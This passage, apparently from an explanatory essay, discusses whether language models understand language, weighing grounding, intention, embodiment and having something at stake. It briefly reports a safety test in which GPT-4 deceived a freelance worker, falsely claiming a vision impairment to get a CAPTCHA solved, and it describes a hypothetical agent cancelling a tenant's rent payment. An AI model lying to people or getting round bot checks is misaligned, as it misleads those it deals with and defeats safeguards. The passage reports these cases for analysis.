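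Zimmerman and colleagues don't claim that models understand as people do, or that they have shown reasoning. Their tasks test whether models can use the content of an instruction, which is mostly inferential competence. A model could pass them all without being able to recognise a wasp or having anything it wants to tell someone. The experiments therefore don't refute Bender's argument about communicative intent, but they do refute the view that models only stitch words together.

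### What people have that models may lack

According to the parity argument, people are next-word predictors and understand what they say, so the rule that predictors can't understand is false. People are a doubtful counterexample, since speakers usually have a message before they have the words. But the rule has little support anyway, because it commits the redescription fallacy.

Refuting the rule doesn't give us a reason to think that models understand. Even if people and models both predicted words, people might understand because of something else that models lack. The main candidates are grounding, intention, embodiment and having something at stake.

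Grounding is the connection between words and the things they refer to. A system that learns only from text never encounters those things. But people also often use words for things they couldn't identify. The philosopher Hilary Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet he still meant elms when he said "elm", because others in his community could tell the difference. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, whom Millière and Buckner discuss, argue that language models may refer to things in a similar way, since they learn from that community's texts.

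Grzankowski and colleagues also mention Putnam's example of an ant that walks across sand and happens to trace a line that looks like Winston Churchill. The line isn't a picture of Churchill, because the ant has no connection with him. But a model's sentence about Churchill is connected to him through texts that go back to people who knew him. However, Putnam also thought that speakers must intend to refer to the same thing as everyone else, and it is unclear whether models can have that intention.

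Grounding therefore matters a lot if understanding includes recognising things, and much less if it means drawing the right conclusions from a sentence. The difference in grounding between people and models is also shrinking, because many current models accept images as well as text.

Lack of intention is the more serious difference when a model speaks. Millière and Buckner imagine a model ending a paragraph about a retiring chief executive with "She left the company in a strong position." Either the company or the woman could be in a strong position. We could ask a human writer which they meant, but for a model there may be no answer, because it may not have meant either. A model can also write accurately about birds when asked to play a scientist and insist that birds are robots when asked to play a conspiracy theorist, so it is hard to find a stable belief behind both.

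But models sometimes appear to act on intentions. In a safety test that Millière and Buckner describe, GPT-4 needed a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its private reasoning that it should make up an excuse, then told the worker it had a vision impairment. People had given it the overall goal, but GPT-4 came up with the lie. This is one anecdote about a system that outsiders couldn't examine, and private reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to what a model does. Changing the model's internal states, as in the planning experiments, would better test whether the stated purpose shaped the reply.

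Intention also matters less for understanding other people than for meaning something by one's own words. A person can understand a letter without having anything to say in reply.

Embodiment probably matters most for feelings. Some researchers think that pain and other experiences require a body, but Grzankowski and colleagues point out that cognitive scientists still dispute this, so it can't serve as a premise everyone must accept. A body seems much less important for algebra. Many words fall in between. A person who has never been seasick may not know how it feels, but can still understand a passenger's complaint well enough to help.

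People also have something to lose. Zimmerman and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that cancels someone's recent payments, including the rent. For the model, this is a series of operations on symbols, but the tenant could be evicted. The agent might be able to explain what eviction is and who might suffer it, so having nothing at stake doesn't show that it lacks understanding in the sense of ability. But a tenant who understood the risk would have a strong reason to check the list before cancelling anything, while an agent may have none unless its training or instructions supply one.
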